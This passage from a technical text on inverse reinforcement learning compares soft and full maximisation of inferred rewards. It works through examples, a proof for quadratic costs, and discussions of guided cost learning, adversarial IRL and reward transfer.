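With $u = 0.9$ and $v = 0.2$, options that succeed 50% and 70% of the time seem to the user to succeed 55% and 69% of the time. The user makes each choice with exactly the same probability as an unbiased user whose options actually succeed 55% and 69% of the time, so an observer can't tell the two users apart from their choices, however long they watch.

Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can detect it by making a favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a biased user who is nearly certain that it is good discounts the failures and keeps choosing it. The test does not work on a user who only overlooks some successes, because that user registers every failure correctly.

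Even experiments may not be enough to answer some questions. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a perfect treatment existed. The theory that he values smoking and the theory that he is addicted and doesn't value it both predict his behaviour across a huge range of situations. People choose between these theories using what they know about addiction, but an algorithm that only fits behaviour doesn't have that knowledge. Steinhardt and Evans mention that people's choices after long thought, expert advice or a trial period could be better evidence. Using this evidence means assuming that such choices are closer to what people really want, and Bob's choices alone can't confirm that.

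## Should the inferred reward be maximised softly or fully?

A robot that infers a reward by assuming the demonstrator was softly optimal can then maximise that reward either softly or fully. The softly optimal policy reproduces much of the demonstrator's randomness. Dropping the entropy bonus and maximising the reward fully should outperform the demonstrator if the inferred reward is right, but may do worse if it is wrong.

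### What the soft policy guarantees

The soft policy for the inferred weights $\theta$ matches the demonstrator's feature expectations $\hat\mu$, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for imitation applies to it. If the true reward is $w \cdot \phi(s,a)$, the soft policy earns the same true return as the demonstrator, whatever the weights $w$ are. This holds even if the inferred weights are wrong or the demonstrator isn't softly optimal.

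However, the features must include everything that matters. Suppose one of the two identical motorways in the earlier example has a toll that the features leave out, and the driver always takes the free one. The soft policy splits its motorway trips evenly, so it takes the tolled one on 35% of mornings. The guarantee also covers only the environment where the observer recorded the demonstrations. With few recordings, $\hat\mu$ is uncertain.

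A policy that matches the demonstrator also loses as much to mistakes, on average, as the demonstrator does. Ito and Kashima warn that the randomness of entropy-regularised controllers severely limits their use where safety is critical.

A policy $\hat\pi$ that fully maximises the inferred reward does at least as well as the demonstrator under that reward, so $\theta \cdot \mu(\hat\pi) \ge \theta \cdot \hat\mu$. But the difference in true return is $w \cdot (\mu(\hat\pi) - \hat\mu)$, which can be negative if $w$ and $\theta$ differ. If the demonstrator is softly optimal, the inferred reward ranks policies correctly in the original environment, so $\hat\pi$ is optimal there under the true reward. Without that assumption, there is no general guarantee on the true return of $\hat\pi$.

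### A case where full maximisation loses

In the room with four exits, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator who values each exit 0.89 above A chooses the room 71% of the time. An observer who assumes soft optimality infers that A is better than each exit by 0.5. An agent that fully maximises this inferred reward always chooses A. By the demonstrator's values, it loses 0.89 on the 71% of occasions when the demonstrator would have chosen the room, so it receives 0.63 less on average. The soft policy for the same inferred reward chooses the room 71% of the time, so it receives the same average reward as the demonstrator, even though the inferred reward wrongly ranks A above the exits.

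If the demonstrator is softly optimal instead, the inference is right and always choosing A earns 0.35 more than the demonstrator. The agent can also use a temperature between soft and full maximisation. The table shows the agent's average gain or loss in reward, excluding any entropy bonus.

| Agent's temperature | Chooses the room | Gain if the demonstrator is softly optimal | Gain if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational |
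|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | −0.02 | +0.04 |
| 1, as assumed in the inference | 71% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 60% | +0.06 | −0.10 |
| 0.2 | 25% | +0.23 | −0.41 |
| 0 (full maximisation) | 0% | +0.35 | −0.63 |

Lowering the temperature raises the possible gain and the possible loss in the same proportion. If the demonstrator must be either softly or perfectly optimal, the observer should be at least 64% confident in soft optimality before lowering it. Even then, lowering it helps only if the demonstrator's behaviour varies because of error and not in response to hidden factors.

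Gleave and Toyer note that multiplying a reward by a constant makes the soft policy more or less random. An engineer who rescales rewards before training can therefore change the temperature by accident, and the policy may no longer match the demonstrator.

### Why full maximisation is safe with quadratic costs

The helicopter experiment described earlier combined soft inference with full maximisation. Ziebart and colleagues used maximum causal entropy to learn a cost function from noisy hovering flights, and the optimal controller for that cost function had a lower true cost than the flights.

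Ziebart and colleagues say that with quadratic costs, such a controller is always at least as good as the demonstrator. To prove this, suppose the state follows $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t$, where $w_t$ is a random disturbance, and the true cost of each step is $x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t$, which is never negative. The features are the squares and products of the state variables and, separately, of the action variables. The soft policy matches the demonstrator's expected feature totals, so it has the same expected true cost.

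As we saw, the soft policy in this setting is the optimal controller for the learned cost plus independent noise with an average of zero:

$$u_t = -K_t x_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

Now run the same controller without the noise, from the same start and with the same disturbances, and call its states $\bar x_t$. The difference $e_t = x_t - \bar x_t$ starts at zero and follows $e_{t+1} = (A - BK_t)e_t + B\varepsilon_t$. It depends only on the noise, so it averages zero and is independent of $\bar x_t$. The cross terms in the expected cost therefore vanish, which leaves

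$$\mathbb{E}[x_t^\top Q x_t] = \mathbb{E}[\bar x_t^\top Q \bar x_t] + \mathbb{E}[e_t^\top Q e_t].$$

The last term can't be negative. The same argument works for the actions, which differ by $\varepsilon_t - K_t e_t$. The noise-free controller's true cost is therefore no higher than the demonstrator's.

The proof doesn't assume a softly optimal demonstrator, but if the demonstrator is biased, the learned policy will be biased too. Suppose a driver starts off centre by a random distance $x$ with a standard deviation of 1 metre and makes a correction $u$, and the true cost is $(x+u)^2 + u^2$. The best response is to correct half of the error, which gives an average cost of 0.50. If the driver corrects 80% of it on average, with noise of 0.1 metres, the average cost is 0.70. A policy that fully maximises the learned reward removes the noise but still corrects 80% of the error, so its average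 cost is 0.68.

This argument doesn't apply to the room with four exits. There, the entropy bonus changes which action the agent usually takes, so the soft policy isn't the fully optimal policy plus harmless noise.

### Guided cost learning

Robots often have continuous states and unknown dynamics, which rule out an exact soft Bellman recursion. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) uses sampling instead. It keeps the 2008 maximum entropy model, $p(\tau) \propto e^{-c(\tau)}$, where $c(\tau)$ is the cost of a trajectory. It therefore also keeps that model's bias towards risky actions when outcomes are random.

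To compute the likelihood of the demonstrations, the algorithm must sum $e^{-c(\tau)}$ over all possible trajectories. It estimates this sum from trajectories the robot tries, dividing each one's contribution by the probability of sampling it. Between updates to the cost, it trains the robot's policy to lower the current cost while keeping some randomness, so the samples come increasingly from the trajectories that contribute most to the sum. The algorithm produces a neural network cost function and a policy trained alongside it.

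Finn and colleagues tested the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot. People gave 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task by moving the robot's arm. In one task, the robot had to place a plate in a rack. The policy trained alongside the cost and a new policy trained on the finished cost both succeeded every time. In the other task, the robot had to pour almonds into a cup placed where it hadn't been in the demonstrations. The policy trained alongside the cost succeeded 84.7% of the time, compared with only 34% for a new policy trained on the finished cost.

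Finn and colleagues explain that the learned cost is accurate only near the behaviour it was learned from. While the cost is still being learned, the algorithm can raise it wherever the robot strays from the demonstrations. Once the cost is fixed, a new policy can exploit errors that earlier samples did not reveal. They suggest keeping the policy and discarding the cost in such cases. The experiment did not compare temperatures, so it doesn't show that a soft policy would have avoided the problem.

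### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a classifier to tell the demonstrator's actions from those of a learned policy $\pi$. The classifier's estimate of the probability that an action came from the demonstrator has the form

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

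The policy learns to fool the classifier by maximising $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. The average of $-\log \pi$ is the policy's entropy, so the policy learns to be softly optimal for the reward $f$ at a temperature of 1.

If training succeeds, the classifier can no longer tell the two apart, so $D$ is one half everywhere and $f$ is the log-policy reward. As we saw, this reward transfers no better than a copy of the policy.

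To learn a reward that transfers, Fu and colleagues split $f$ into a reward and a shaping term:

$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

If the true reward depends only on the state, every action has only one possible outcome and chains of links connect all the states, then $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant, and $h$ equals the soft value plus a constant. Gleave and Toyer show that the last condition can easily fail. If a gridworld is coloured like a chessboard and every move leads to an adjacent square, black squares are never linked to white ones. Adding an action that leaves the agent in place fixes this. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard robotics and Atari benchmarks meet the condition, and they note that the algorithm may not reach the global optimum that the theorem requires.

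Fu and colleagues tested transfer in two simulated tasks. In one, an agent learned from demonstrations in a maze and then had to reach the goal after a wall had moved. In the other, a four-legged "ant" had to move forward after two of its legs were shrunk and disabled. They compared the method with generative adversarial imitation learning, which also uses a classifier but produces only a policy. The table shows the average return over five runs, where higher is better.

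| What the agent used | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reward, states only | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| Adversarial reward, states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Policy from generative adversarial imitation | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

The state-only reward worked almost as well as the true reward in the maze, but gave less than half the return with the ant. Restricting the reward to states can also hurt imitation in the original environment. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, it lowered the return from 1,840 to 892.

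Rawat and Rust explain why generative adversarial imitation doesn't provide a portable reward. Its classifier learns how often the demonstrator visits each state and takes each action, compared with the policy. Those frequencies depend on the dynamics, so any reward based on them does too.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning is also less closely related to maximum causal entropy than its derivation suggests. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (Arenz and Neumann, 2020) shows that the algorithm's gradient agrees with the maximum likelihood gradient only once the policy matches the demonstrations perfectly. Before that, the algorithm reduces the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which mainly penalises behaviour the demonstrator rarely shows, whereas maximum likelihood mainly penalises failing to reproduce behaviour the demonstrator does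 show.

The choice between the two measures matters when the policy can't match the demonstrator. Suppose a driver passes an obstacle on the left or right equally often, but the policy can represent only a single bell curve of steering angles. Maximum likelihood centres the curve between the two, so the car heads for the obstacle. Minimising the reverse divergence favours one side. This is safer, but the policy no longer matches the driver's average features, so the matching guarantee doesn't apply.

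### Retraining in a changed environment

Even a reward that is correct up to a constant can mislead an agent whose actions affect how long the task lasts. If each minute of driving is worth −1, adding 2 per minute makes the slowest road the best. The constant is harmless if every episode has the same length, or if the agent keeps receiving it after arrival. Gleave and Toyer warn that many implementations assume a reward of zero once an episode ends. They note that in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a fixed positive reward for every step before the episode ends is enough to produce seemingly competent behaviour. Good performance in Hopper may therefore be weak evidence that the learned reward is correct.

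Acting softly can also cause problems in a new environment, because the agent still seeks the entropy bonus. If someone adds 16 more exits of the same value to the room, a softly optimal agent that correctly values A 0.5 above each exit chooses the room 92% of the time, up from 71%. An agent that fully maximises the same reward still chooses A.

Recent work has improved transfer, mostly without comparing soft and full maximisation. Villin and colleagues let the observer choose the environments in which to watch the demonstrator. Their method first cycles through the available environments to get a rough reward estimate, then picks those that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. They prove a bound on the amount of data needed for the reward to transfer to any dynamics, and the bound's rate doesn't depend on how many environments are available. But their guarantee is for an agent that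 softly maximises the inferred reward.

*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests rewards in RecSim, a simulated recommendation service, by increasingly withholding each simulated user's preferred genre. This pushes the best policy into situations that the demonstrations rarely or never covered. For every additional 10% of time spent in such situations, two earlier methods, IQ-Learn and GenPQR, lost about 17 percentage points of return. The paper's new method showed no clear loss, with an estimated change of +2.6 points (95% interval −3.2 to 8.3). The test computed the best policy for each reward exactly, so planning errors did not affect the comparison.

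*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) avoids alternating between reward and policy updates, and recovers the reward only at the end. New policies trained on that reward achieved the best or nearly the best results in most of its maze and simulated kitchen tasks. For two harder manipulation tasks, the paper tests only whether the reward distinguishes good trajectories from bad ones. This is weaker evidence that full maximisation is safe, because a reward can rank every recorded trajectory correctly and still give its highest score to a bad one that was never recorded.
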